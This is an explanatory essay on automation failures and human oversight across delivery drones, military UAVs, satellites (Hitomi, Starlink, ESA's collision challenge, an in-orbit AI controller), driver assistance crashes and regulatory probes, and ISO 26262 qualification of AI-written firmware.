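On December 16, 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, without injuring anyone. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, reports that one drone cut power to its six propellers 217 feet above the ground while returning to land. Four minutes later, the other did the same at 183 feet.

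In its statement of probable cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, the NTSB blames "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". According to Bloomberg, the update made false readings more likely from the drones' lidar, which measures height by bouncing laser pulses off the ground. The software treated these readings as a sign that the drones had landed and switched off the propellers, as it should after a real landing.

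Bloomberg attributed the false readings to rain, but according to FLYING, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

Bloomberg also reported that Amazon had removed a backup. The previous model, the MK27, had two squat switches, metal prongs that press in when the drone touches the ground. An unnamed person familiar with the design said the software accepted a landing only if at least two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) indicated one. A false lidar reading could shut down the propellers only if at least one switch was also wrong. If each switch wrongly indicated a landing once in 1,000 times, independently of the other sensors, the switches would prevent about 499 of every 500 shutdowns that false lidar readings would otherwise cause.

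Amazon called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented the crashes. The company said it had found other ways to perform the switches' function. The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention the switches. But if the unnamed person described the MK27 correctly, its voting system would very probably have rejected this error.

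A human supervisor could have done little once the power was off. Ignoring air resistance, an object falls 217 feet in about 3.7 seconds, which leaves almost no time to notice the problem and restart six propellers. A supervisor who understood the first crash in the four minutes before the second could have kept the other drone in the air for a while, but it would still have had to land with the same software.

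The crashes also support testing updates away from the public. Amazon was testing the software at a closed range, so the fault destroyed test drones but did not damage customers' property. But testing did not reveal that dust could interfere with the altitude sensors, a case of distribution shift that Amazon discovered only after it began flying in the Arizona desert. Amazon paused deliveries in January 2025, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved changes to the altitude-sensing system that March.

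### Two drones and one crane

A later accident gave supervisors more time to act. On October 1, 2025, two MK30s hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident occurred on October 1* (2025) reproduces the NTSB's accounts, which give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstructions |
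| 07:30–08:00 | A construction crew raises the crane |
| 09:49 | A drone hits the crane, and its data stops |
| 09:56 | Another drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:58 | It hits the same crane |

Amazon's crew scanned for obstacles twice a day and was not due to scan again until about midday. Both drones therefore flew with the same out-of-date information, which made this a common-mode failure. Their onboard sensors did not prevent the collisions either.

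The second drone took off more than seven minutes after data from the first was lost, which left enough time to stop the departure. The NTSB's accounts do not cover what Amazon's staff saw during those minutes, so it is unclear whether they overlooked a warning, received none, or saw the signal loss and treated it as routine. A rule that automatically stopped departures along a route after an unexplained loss of contact would have prevented the later collision without depending on anyone's attention.

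MK30s have also hit cables. One clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025 as it climbed away from a delivery. *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) reports that another hit a fibre-optic cable and a garage in a Detroit suburb on November 20, 2026. The drones may have trouble detecting thin cables, but two collisions do not establish a pattern, and the FAA is still investigating the Michigan crash.

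### The Watchkeeper losses

The British Army's Watchkeeper surveillance drone has crashed both because its automation failed and because a pilot intervened. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* describes an official inquiry into an October 2014 crash in Wales. The drone's system wrongly registered a landing while still approaching the runway, and pitched the aircraft into the ground. A similar error occurred in Amazon's MK30 delivery drones ten years later.

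In June 2018, the opposite error occurred with another Watchkeeper at the same airfield. Forces News, reporting the Ministry of Defence's findings, says that the drone touched down beyond its planned landing point and the computer failed to register the landing. As the drone neared the end of the runway, the system aborted the landing and powered up the engine, and the drone climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres. The drone glided over a road and hit a tree near a school, 900 metres past the planned landing point.

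If the drone was climbing normally, the pilot would have done better to let it keep climbing and try to land again. Cutting the engine would then be a case of under-reliance, like the Vincennes crew's disregard of Aegis. But the pilot had seconds to decide and had just seen the automation misjudge a landing.

The pilot's employer and the manufacturer may share the blame. By the time of that report, crashes had wrecked five of the Army's 54 Watchkeepers. According to Janes, after inquiries into two that crashed in early 2017, the former head of the UK's Defence Safety Authority criticised the manufacturer, Thales, and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". He also said they had made the system too complex for its crews. Crews can hardly judge when to overrule a machine if the organisations responsible for it do not fully understand it.

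### Rules for flights beyond the operator's sight

Under Part 107, the FAA's ordinary rules for small drones, a pilot must keep the drone in sight and fly only one at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver. Larger delivery services operate under air-carrier certificates, which seven drone operators hold, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026). Amazon's flights in Tolleson also needed an exemption.

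In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, that would let qualified companies fly drones beyond the operator's sight without seeking a waiver for each kind of operation. The FAA has until December 7, 2026 to issue the final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under federal review on December 3.

The proposal would require each company to appoint an operations supervisor with final authority over the safety of all its drones. Flight coordinators would watch flights and intervene when necessary. AirData, a drone software company, says that each coordinator could oversee several aircraft. But SkyTrade, another company in the industry, says that the proposal requires a coordinator only if the drone manufacturer's instructions do. A drone might therefore fly with nobody watching it, not even the person legally responsible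 for the flight.

The proposal would also change right-of-way rules so that, in some airspace, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones. Their pilots would have to spot a small object that they seldom encounter, which people are bad at because of the prevalence effect. Ryan notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

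The European Union's 2019 drone regulation puts most flights beyond the pilot's sight in a "specific" category. Operators generally need permission for these flights from a national authority, which bases its decision on a risk assessment. The operator must assign a competent remote pilot to each flight. If the drone flies autonomously, with no pilot able to intervene, the operator must instead divide the pilot's duties among its staff.

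### Whether automation prevents more crashes than it causes

Supporters of automation argue that it prevents more crashes than it causes, because human error also causes drones to crash. In 2004, Kevin Williams, a researcher at the FAA, reviewed US military drone accidents and found that human factors contributed to between 21% and 68% of them, depending on the type of aircraft. Automation could therefore have prevented many crashes, but the figures do not measure how many new ones it would have caused. They also come from aircraft that were much less automated than today's.

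Delivery drones are more usefully compared with the car trips they replace. FLYING reports that Walmart's partners Zipline and Wing have together made more than 2 million deliveries. Even if none of those deliveries had killed anyone, the rule of three would show only that fewer than 1.5 in a million end in a death.

At the US rate of roughly 1.25 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about one in 16 million five-mile drives to a shop ends in a fatal crash. If each drone delivery replaces one such drive, showing with 95% confidence that drones are at least as safe would take about 48 million deliveries without a death. Drones may well pass that test, since they carry no occupants and take cars off the road. Amazon wants to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. At that rate, 48 million deliveries would take about five weeks, but Amazon would already be making more than a million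 a day.

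## Satellites

A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet about every 90 minutes, and any one ground station can reach it for only a few minutes at a time. Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray telescope, could communicate with its main control station five times a day. If each contact lasted 11 minutes, as the last normal one did, staff there saw live data for less than an hour a day.

Operators can add more ground stations, but the satellite's software still has to handle many faults alone. If the solar panels turn away from the Sun, for instance, the battery may run out before anyone on the ground notices. Engineers therefore give satellites a safe mode, a simple backup program that points the panels at the Sun and waits for commands. Since a repair crew can almost never visit, a satellite may not survive a faulty safe mode.

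### The loss of Hitomi

Japan's space agency launched Hitomi on February 17, 2016 and lost it on March 26. The satellite had gyroscopes to measure how fast it was turning and star trackers, cameras that work out its direction from the stars. Gyroscopes have small errors that build up over time, so the software used star-tracker data to estimate the error and subtract it. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs what went wrong, in Japanese time:

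1. At about 03:22 Hitomi finished turning towards a new target, nine minutes after its contact with the main station had ended.
2. At about 04:10 the software reset its estimate of the gyroscope error. The estimate normally jumped after a reset and then settled as star-tracker data came in. This time the star tracker lost its lock on the stars, and the estimate stuck at 21.7° per hour.
3. The star tracker recovered about four minutes later. By then its reading differed from the software's calculation by more than 1°, so the software rejected it.
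4. The software calculated that the satellite was rotating, although it was still. It used a spinning wheel inside the satellite to cancel this imaginary rotation, which made Hitomi really rotate.
5. Magnetic devices that should have kept the wheels from spinning too fast did not work properly, because the satellite was pointing the wrong way. Soon after 10:04 the wheels reached their limit.
6. Hitomi switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. The thrusters had the wrong settings and made it spin faster, and at about 10:37 it broke apart.

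The original error turned the satellite at only 21.7° per hour, a rate at which a full turn takes more than 16 hours. JAXA calculated that the solar panels could withstand about 150° per second, some 25,000 times as fast. The satellite stayed intact for nearly six hours at the slow rate, and the safe mode then destroyed it in about half an hour.

This was all conventional automation. Several safeguards could have stopped the sequence, but each depended on another part of the system being right. The rule that rejected the star tracker relied on the software's own calculation being more accurate. Hitomi also had a Sun sensor, but the software instead used the same faulty calculation to check whether the panels faced the Sun, so it detected no problem even when they were about 123° off. The designers had left the Sun sensor out of this check because its narrow field of view might have triggered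 safe mode unnecessarily and reduced observing time.

The designers had also chosen not to have the satellite respond automatically if its software kept rejecting star-tracker data, because they expected ground staff to watch for this. JAXA found that nobody had properly explained this task to the staff. Meanwhile, the staff were relying on the automation. At 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52, overseas stations received data from Hitomi showing low power and abnormal temperatures, but JAXA was no longer monitoring such data from those stations. It had watched the satellite around the clock until February 28, then less closely, and from March 17 it used the overseas stations only to measure the satellite's distance.

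That looks like organisational complacency, especially as the star trackers had already malfunctioned 19 times and engineers had not finished adjusting them. But JAXA also blamed heavy workloads and poor preparation, which contributed to the wrong thruster settings. Hitomi needed new settings after it extended a long boom in orbit. An employee of a support company entered some negative numbers without knowing that they had to be converted to positive ones first. A colleague was supposed to test the settings in a simulator but never learned that they needed checking. JAXA ordered the upload without confirming that anyone had run the test. The error did no harm for four weeks, until the satellite needed its safe mode.

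### How operators judge a collision warning

Satellites also depend on automation to avoid collisions. A US military centre tracks objects in orbit and sends operators a warning when two may pass close to each other. The warning gives their expected positions and speeds and the uncertainty in each. An operator typically receives about three updates a day for a week.

From each message, the operator calculates the probability of a collision. In a simple case where the uncertainty is the same in every direction, this is approximately

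*P* = *R*²/(2*σ*²) × e^(−*d*²/(2*σ*²))

where *R* is how close the objects' centres must come for them to collide, *d* is the expected distance between them as they pass, and *σ* is the uncertainty in that distance. Suppose *R* is 10 metres and *d* is 500 metres. If *σ* is 10 kilometres, the probability is 1 in 2 million. As tracking improves and *σ* falls to 350 metres, the probability rises to about 1 in 6,800. When *σ* reaches 100 metres, it drops to 1 in 54 million.

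A low collision probability can mean that two objects will almost certainly miss each other, or that nobody knows well enough where they are. Many operators move a satellite when the probability reaches 1 in 10,000. They usually have to plan the move at least two days ahead, when the estimate may still change a great deal.

### ESA's machine-learning challenge

In 2019 the European Space Agency (ESA) held a competition to test whether machine learning could predict how the estimated risk of a collision would change before a close approach. *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (Uriot, Abay and colleagues, 2020) describes the data, which covered 15,321 close approaches to satellites between 2015 and 2019. Only 30 of them (0.2%) had a final risk of at least 1 in 10,000. To have more examples, the organisers counted a final risk of at least 1 in a million as high, which gave 515 (3.4%),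 but the classes were still severely imbalanced.

Teams had to predict the final risk from messages sent at least two days before the closest approach. The organisers compared their predictions with a baseline that repeated the latest risk estimate. Only 12 of 97 teams beat it. Four of the top ten, including the winner, were worse than the baseline at separating high-risk from low-risk events, but ranked above it because their predictions for high-risk events were closer to the actual risk.

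The winning team had tried several machine-learning methods, which did well on the training data and badly on the test data. It won with a short list of hand-written rules, such as raising any risk estimate that was just below the threshold. These rules suited the competition's test set, which contained an unusually large share of high-risk events. When Uriot and colleagues used random samples of the data instead, the rules scored 14% worse than the baseline, while a standard machine-learning model scored 1.3% better. Uriot and colleagues consider even that gain valuable, given what satellites cost.

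The competition is one of the few direct measurements of rare-event blindness, the failure to notice or predict events because they are rare. All of the top ten teams missed the same 11 of the 150 high-risk events in the test. The estimated risk for those 11 was very low two days ahead and then jumped, with no earlier trend. Rarity only partly explains the misses, because the measurements for these events were also unusually uncertain, and a human expert might have missed them too.

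The organisers also removed warnings that came before an avoidance manoeuvre, because the manoeuvre changed the outcome, but these were the most instructive cases. A model trained on the remaining warnings would have learned mostly from approaches where operators had decided not to manoeuvre.

### Starlink's automated manoeuvres

SpaceX runs more than 11,000 Starlink internet satellites, which avoid collisions automatically. In its half-yearly report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) counted 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026, or one every 76 seconds. That was up from 148,696 in the previous six months, according to Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. A fixed rule could trigger these manoeuvres without AI.

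Starlink makes so many manoeuvres partly because SpaceX moves its satellites when the risk of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, a threshold about 330 times stricter than the usual 1 in 10,000. This leaves room for error. If the software underestimated every risk a hundredfold, a satellite would still move once the true risk passed 3 in 100,000, a level many operators would accept without moving.

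The strict threshold gives much less protection when the software has the wrong position for the other satellite. WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reports that in six months Starlink satellites had about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. Only about half of the other operators of manoeuvring satellites shared their flight paths. Without this information, tracking systems can lose a satellite for hours or days.

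### An AI controller in orbit

On October 30, 2025, researchers at the University of Würzburg in Germany used AI to control which way a satellite pointed. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann et al., 2025) describes this as the first successful test of its kind in orbit. The researchers trained a neural network entirely in simulation, rewarding it for reaching the target direction quickly and staying there, then uploaded it to InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite. The network turned the satellite to within 1° of the target in 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining four and a half minutes of the test.

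The researchers limited what the network could do. The software capped the speed of the satellite's wheels, and a separate program, the Safety Cage, switched the AI off if the satellite turned faster than 20° per second. The researchers had tightened the limits after uploading the network, so it hadn't trained with the tighter ones. It coped in the first test, but they retrained it because it might have turned the satellite too fast and triggered a shutdown. They supervised early tests live, during contacts with the satellite of at most 12 minutes. Later tests ran unsupervised for up to 15 minutes.

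These limits would have stopped a fast spin like Hitomi's final one, provided the satellite measured its rotation correctly. But the experiments used only gyroscopes to track InnoCube's direction, so a faulty gyroscope could have given wrong readings to both the AI and the Safety Cage. That was an acceptable risk for a short test on a small research satellite. A few successful manoeuvres are also little evidence of how often the controller would fail over years of use.

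### If the manoeuvres stopped

Objects in low orbit typically meet at about 10 kilometres per second. *A new CRASH Clock measures the chance of satellite collisions* (Lawler, 2026) calculates that a piece of debris the size of a hockey puck would hit a satellite with the energy of two kilograms of TNT. The impact would scatter dozens of new fragments into the paths of other satellites. Radar stations typically need about 100 days to catalogue half of the debris from such a collision, and nobody can collect the debris.

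The CRASH Clock estimates how long it would take, on average, for two tracked objects to pass close enough for a possible collision if every satellite lost the ability to manoeuvre and control its orientation. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, put it at 164 days in 2018, 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days in May 2026. If the average time is *τ*, the chance of at least one such approach within a time *t* is

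1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)

For a one-day outage, that chance rose from 0.6% in 2018 to 33% in May 2026.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a possible collision. Thiele and colleagues used a distance of 10 metres between the centres of two satellites, because many satellites have long solar panels. With roughly half that distance, the figure for June 2025 rises from 5.5 days to 23, and the chance of a collision during a one-day outage falls from 17% to 4%. The downward trend is similar under this stricter definition, which gives 701 days for 2018.

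A total loss of control is unlikely, but Lawler lists a severe solar storm, a cyberattack and a bad software update as possible causes. A bad update would probably affect only one company's satellites. If that company were SpaceX, the danger would be almost as great as in a total loss of control, because in June 2025 the average time to a possible collision involving a Starlink satellite was about six days, close to the figure for all objects.

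Thiele and colleagues compare a single collision in low orbit to a major oil spill. Satellites could keep working afterward, but at higher risk. A chain reaction, in which debris from each collision causes more collisions, would take decades or centuries to develop. At Starlink's altitude, the thin atmosphere gradually drags debris down. However, Lawler cites an analysis that found this altitude already crowded enough for a chain reaction to begin.

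### What people can still check

The last collision between two satellites was in 2009, and nearly 20 times as many are now in orbit. Lawler attributes the lack of collisions since then to careful design and manoeuvres, along with some luck. Given that record, it would make little sense to switch to a system in which a person approves every manoeuvre.

Some operators can have people check every warning, although the usual objection to human checking is that there are too many. ESA's 515 high-risk events were spread over more than four years, or about two a week, and its staff can examine each one. Starlink makes about 1,140 manoeuvres a day. If each review took an hour, SpaceX would need more than 140 reviewers on duty every day. It could perhaps afford them, but they would approve one harmless manoeuvre after another, and approval fatigue would soon set in. Reviewing manoeuvres could also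 catch only the unnecessary ones, which waste a little fuel. It would miss the dangerous error, which is failing to move when a collision is coming.

People would do better to review some of the warnings the software did not act on. A random sample would contain hardly any dangerous cases, so they should choose warnings with poor tracking data or a sudden change in risk, like the 11 events that ESA's top teams missed.

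People can also look for faulty data. SpaceX reports that some operators publish flight paths that are physically impossible or understate the uncertainty in them. A person can phone the operator, if contact details exist. People can also look for patterns in the manoeuvres. Ten satellites accounted for 13,541 of Starlink's manoeuvres in the latest report, and four of the ten belonged to one company, Satellogic. Better coordination with that company could make thousands of manoeuvres unnecessary.

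One satellite operator's staff can sometimes catch a risk that another company's system misses. Thiele and colleagues note that in 2019 a bug in SpaceX's alert system hid a rising collision risk between a Starlink satellite and one of ESA's, and ESA moved its satellite out of the way.

Satellite software and backup settings change far less often than satellites manoeuvre, so people have time to check each change thoroughly. After losing its Hitomi satellite, JAXA told its other satellite teams to upload new control settings only if they had verified them before launch or tested them in a simulator. It also told them to use independent measurements, such as Sun sensor readings or solar panel power, to detect when a satellite is pointing the wrong way.

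## Cars, driver assistance and firmware

Both drivers and engineers can rely too much on a car's software. A driver may stop watching a system that steers and brakes, and an engineer may accept AI-written firmware without checking it properly.

Most systems that steer and brake in cars on sale today are "Level 2" driver assistance. The driver has to watch the road, be ready to take over at any moment and accept legal responsibility for a crash. Waymo's robotaxis have no such driver, so their safety record is little evidence of how well people supervise a car.

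### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Experimental software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed what the software calculated as the car approached at about 44 mph:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
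|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

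Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

When the software registered an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was alerted only after the delay, 0.2 seconds before impact. If the software's limited braking could not prevent a collision, Uber's design also ruled out braking harder to make it less severe. Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Roughly 22 metres remained when the software registered the emergency, so immediate full braking would at least have made the impact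 much slower.

The car also had Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

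The operator was therefore the main safeguard in an emergency. According to phone records, she was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, including from about six seconds until about one second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

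She had completed the 11.2-mile route 73 times with the software driving, a total of about 800 miles. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. Human drivers in the US have a fatal crash roughly once in 80 million miles, so neither record was long enough to show that the car was safe enough to leave unwatched.

The NTSB also blamed Uber. The company had removed a second operator from its test cars and rarely reviewed video from the camera facing the remaining one. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's braking system on.

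### Autopilot and the 2023 recall

Tesla's Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, is for ordinary drivers rather than trained employees like the Uber operator. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested it in 2016 and became absorbed in emails and calls. "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits", he wrote in an email quoted by Kahn and colleagues.

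The first fatal US crash involving Autopilot happened later that year in Williston, Florida. In a letter quoted by Law&Crime, the NTSB said the driver had used Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had gone long periods without hands-on driving. Autopilot measured the driver's engagement through the steering wheel, a method the NTSB found ineffective.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, examined 956 reported Tesla crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In another 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering and the car left the road.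 In the other 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.

NHTSA also estimated how long the hazard was visible in 109 crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for less than two seconds in eight. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

These figures come only from crashes, so they leave out drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time. They also lack a comparison with crashes without Autopilot, in which many drivers would have braked late too. The figures are good evidence that inattention contributed to these crashes, but they do not show how often drivers using Autopilot are inattentive.

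NHTSA concluded that Tesla's Autopilot gave drivers confidence without doing enough to keep them engaged, and that foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars and sent them a software update. The update made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching the steering feature on and off, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. But Kahn and colleagues note that the update came with no training and that drivers could skip the written summary. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry to determine whether the recall had worked.

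A crash involving Autopilot does not show that the driver over-relied on it. In Texas, a Tesla hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the system.

### How closely drivers watch

Studies that film ordinary drivers can measure attention when nothing goes wrong. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, published two such studies. In one, 29 people drove a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks and were more likely to use their phones or do other distracting things with the system on than with it off. In the other, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles.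 Over the month, they learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they also spent more time on other activities.

Drivers can therefore learn from the reminders that touching the wheel every so often is enough, even if they don't look at the road. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to get around, although a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Both studies were small, and the volunteers knew that researchers were recording them, so other drivers may pay even less attention.

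Better systems give drivers fewer reasons to watch. Guy Mangiamele, whose company tests cars, says in Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* that a driver may go 500 or 1,000 miles before the system gets something wrong. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have one injury crash about every 265,000 miles, and a system that makes one error per 1,000 miles would make about 265 errors over that distance. If one uncaught error in ten injures someone, the driver has to catch about 96% of the errors to match ordinary driving. Yet someone who drives 1,000 miles a month sees only about one.

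Drivers can also be wrong about whether the system is on. Carscoops describes a crash involving Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, for years. Shanahan bent down to pick up a phone, mistakenly believing the system was on, and the car veered into oncoming traffic. In that account, the software made no error, but its years of reliable driving had left Shanahan with "zero worries" about using it at low speed.

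The same article describes a 72-year-old owner who sees poorly at night and says her Tesla stopped her from hitting a pedestrian. Driver assistance can prevent crashes, but a driver who uses it to make up for poor eyesight is also less able to notice when it fails.

### Investigations into Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving can handle city streets and junctions as well as motorways, but the driver still has to supervise it. NHTSA began investigating how the system performs in poor visibility in October 2024, after four crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the step that typically precedes a recall.

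The alleged defect is that Tesla's FSD software does not detect when its cameras can no longer see well enough, so it does not warn the driver. CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Elevates Tesla FSD Probe To Engineering Analysis* (2026) quotes NHTSA's finding that in the crashes it reviewed, the system warned the driver immediately before impact or not at all. In each of the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

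In July the inquiry was still open and covered nine crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) says the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, which would make these omission errors. Drivers who see fog or glare cannot tell how much of it the software can handle.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles may mean the crash rate is very low, but Electrek reports that NHTSA suspects Tesla of under-reporting. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would help the agency calculate crash rates.

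In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations such as running red lights. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), which carries a Xinhua news agency report, gives initial figures of 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. Six describe cars that entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. An attentive driver could usually prevent such a crash if they realised early enough that the car was not going to stop.

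More fatal crashes have come to light since. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases from federal records. Tesla had redacted its explanation of why the two cars stopped, and the later records are also partly redacted. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the drivers missed an obvious fault or had no chance to correct it.

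### How engineers build and check firmware

Drivers cannot inspect a car's firmware, so they depend on the engineers who wrote and tested it. Those engineers follow ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. They start by listing what could go wrong and rating each hazard in three ways: severity (S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous (exposure, E0 to E4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid harm (controllability, C0 to C3). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. If no rating is zero, engineers can find the level by adding the three numbers:

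S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A

A lower total needs only ordinary quality management. If a fault could slam on the brakes at motorway speed, engineers might rate it S3, E4 and C3, which makes it ASIL D. The same fault would be ASIL B if it were dangerous only in a situation that makes up less than 1% of driving (E2).

Over-reliance can make the controllability rating wrong. A hazard is C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm and C3 if fewer than 90% could. Engineers might rate a steering fault C1 because tests show that alert drivers correct it easily. But if a fifth of drivers are looking at their phones when it happens, the right rating is C3, and the firmware needed a level two steps higher. The ratings also apply to a single car, so they do not rise when a million cars share the same firmware.

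After setting the level, engineers write safety requirements, design the software and code it in small units. They test each unit, then the combined program, then the program on the car's hardware. They also keep records that link every requirement to its code and tests. The methods become stricter as the ASIL rises. At ASIL D, the standard highly recommends tests that show each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule such as "brake if there is an obstacle and either the speed is high or the driver presses the pedal", four well-chosen tests out of the eight possible combinations are enough.

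Testing code against its requirements shows whether the code follows them, but not whether the requirements are complete. Uber's software could have passed every test of its prediction rules and still failed in Tempe, because the design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

### Why an AI code generator is hard to qualify

ISO 26262 also covers engineers' tools, such as the compilers that turn source code into a form the hardware can run. Engineers ask whether an error in the tool could put a fault into the car or hide one, and if so, how likely a later step would be to catch the error. If they have high confidence of catching the tool's errors, they need no further evidence about the tool. Otherwise they must qualify it, which means showing that it is dependable enough. They can test it against its specification, assess how its makers developed it or, for less demanding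 uses, point to a good record in similar work.

A conventional code generator suits this process because it always turns the same diagram into the same code. A language model may produce different code for the same request. Engineers can often reduce this randomness, but a small change in wording may still produce a different program. Requests in ordinary language also don't provide a complete specification to test against. When the AI company replaces the model, evidence about the old version may no longer apply.

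AI-written code is probably usable under the standard, because it stays fixed once written and engineers can review and test it as they would a colleague's. Human programmers vary too, and nobody qualifies them as tools. But the safety case then depends on later checks catching the AI's errors, and over-reliance weakens those checks. A reviewer who has read 500 correct AI-written functions may only skim the next one. If the same AI also writes the tests, it may misread a requirement the same way in the code and the tests, and the wrong code will pass.

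Compilers, automatic rule checkers and coverage tools perform consistently on repetitive work, so engineers have good reason to rely on them for whatever they can detect. That leaves human reviewers to check what the tools cannot, above all whether the code does what the car needs.

### AI-written firmware in practice

In a survey of more than 200 people who work on embedded systems in the US, Britain and Germany, about 80% said they used AI tools in development, and about 83% said they had put AI-generated code into production. The survey was published in the *2025 AI in Embedded Systems Report* by RunSafe Security, which sells protection for embedded software and so benefits if customers worry about such code. The figures do not show how much of the code controls anything dangerous, since a script that formats a log file would count as much as a brake controller.

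*Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching* (Abtahi and Azim, 2025) tested whether automated checks can make AI-written firmware safer. GPT-4, a model from 2023, wrote small programs for reading sensors and handling network messages. Automatic tools searched the code for flaws and fed it malformed data, and GPT-4 then tried to fix the problems they found. The process fixed 67.3% of the identified vulnerabilities with GPT-4 alone, and 92.4% when specialised AI agents helped to find threats, improve speed and check compliance. People still had to help with some cases, such as misunderstandings about the hardware.

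That is a substantial improvement, and today's models are much more capable. But the 92.4% covers only vulnerabilities that the process found. If the code had 100 flaws and the tools found 50, fixing 92.4% of those would still leave about 54 in the code. Abtahi and Azim acknowledge that their tests rely heavily on predefined patterns, which limits how well the tests can find new kinds of flaw.

Abtahi and Azim's timing results have a similar weakness. The "worst-case" execution time they report, 8.6 milliseconds, is the longest time in their test runs. If run times vary at random, the chance that the next run takes longer than all of *n* earlier ones is 1/(*n* + 1). After 1,000 runs, a task that repeats 100 times a second has an even chance of exceeding the longest earlier time within ten seconds. For a brake controller with a strict deadline, engineers need an upper limit that they can justify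 from the code and the processor. The tests also ran on an emulator, which cannot fully reproduce the timing of a real device.

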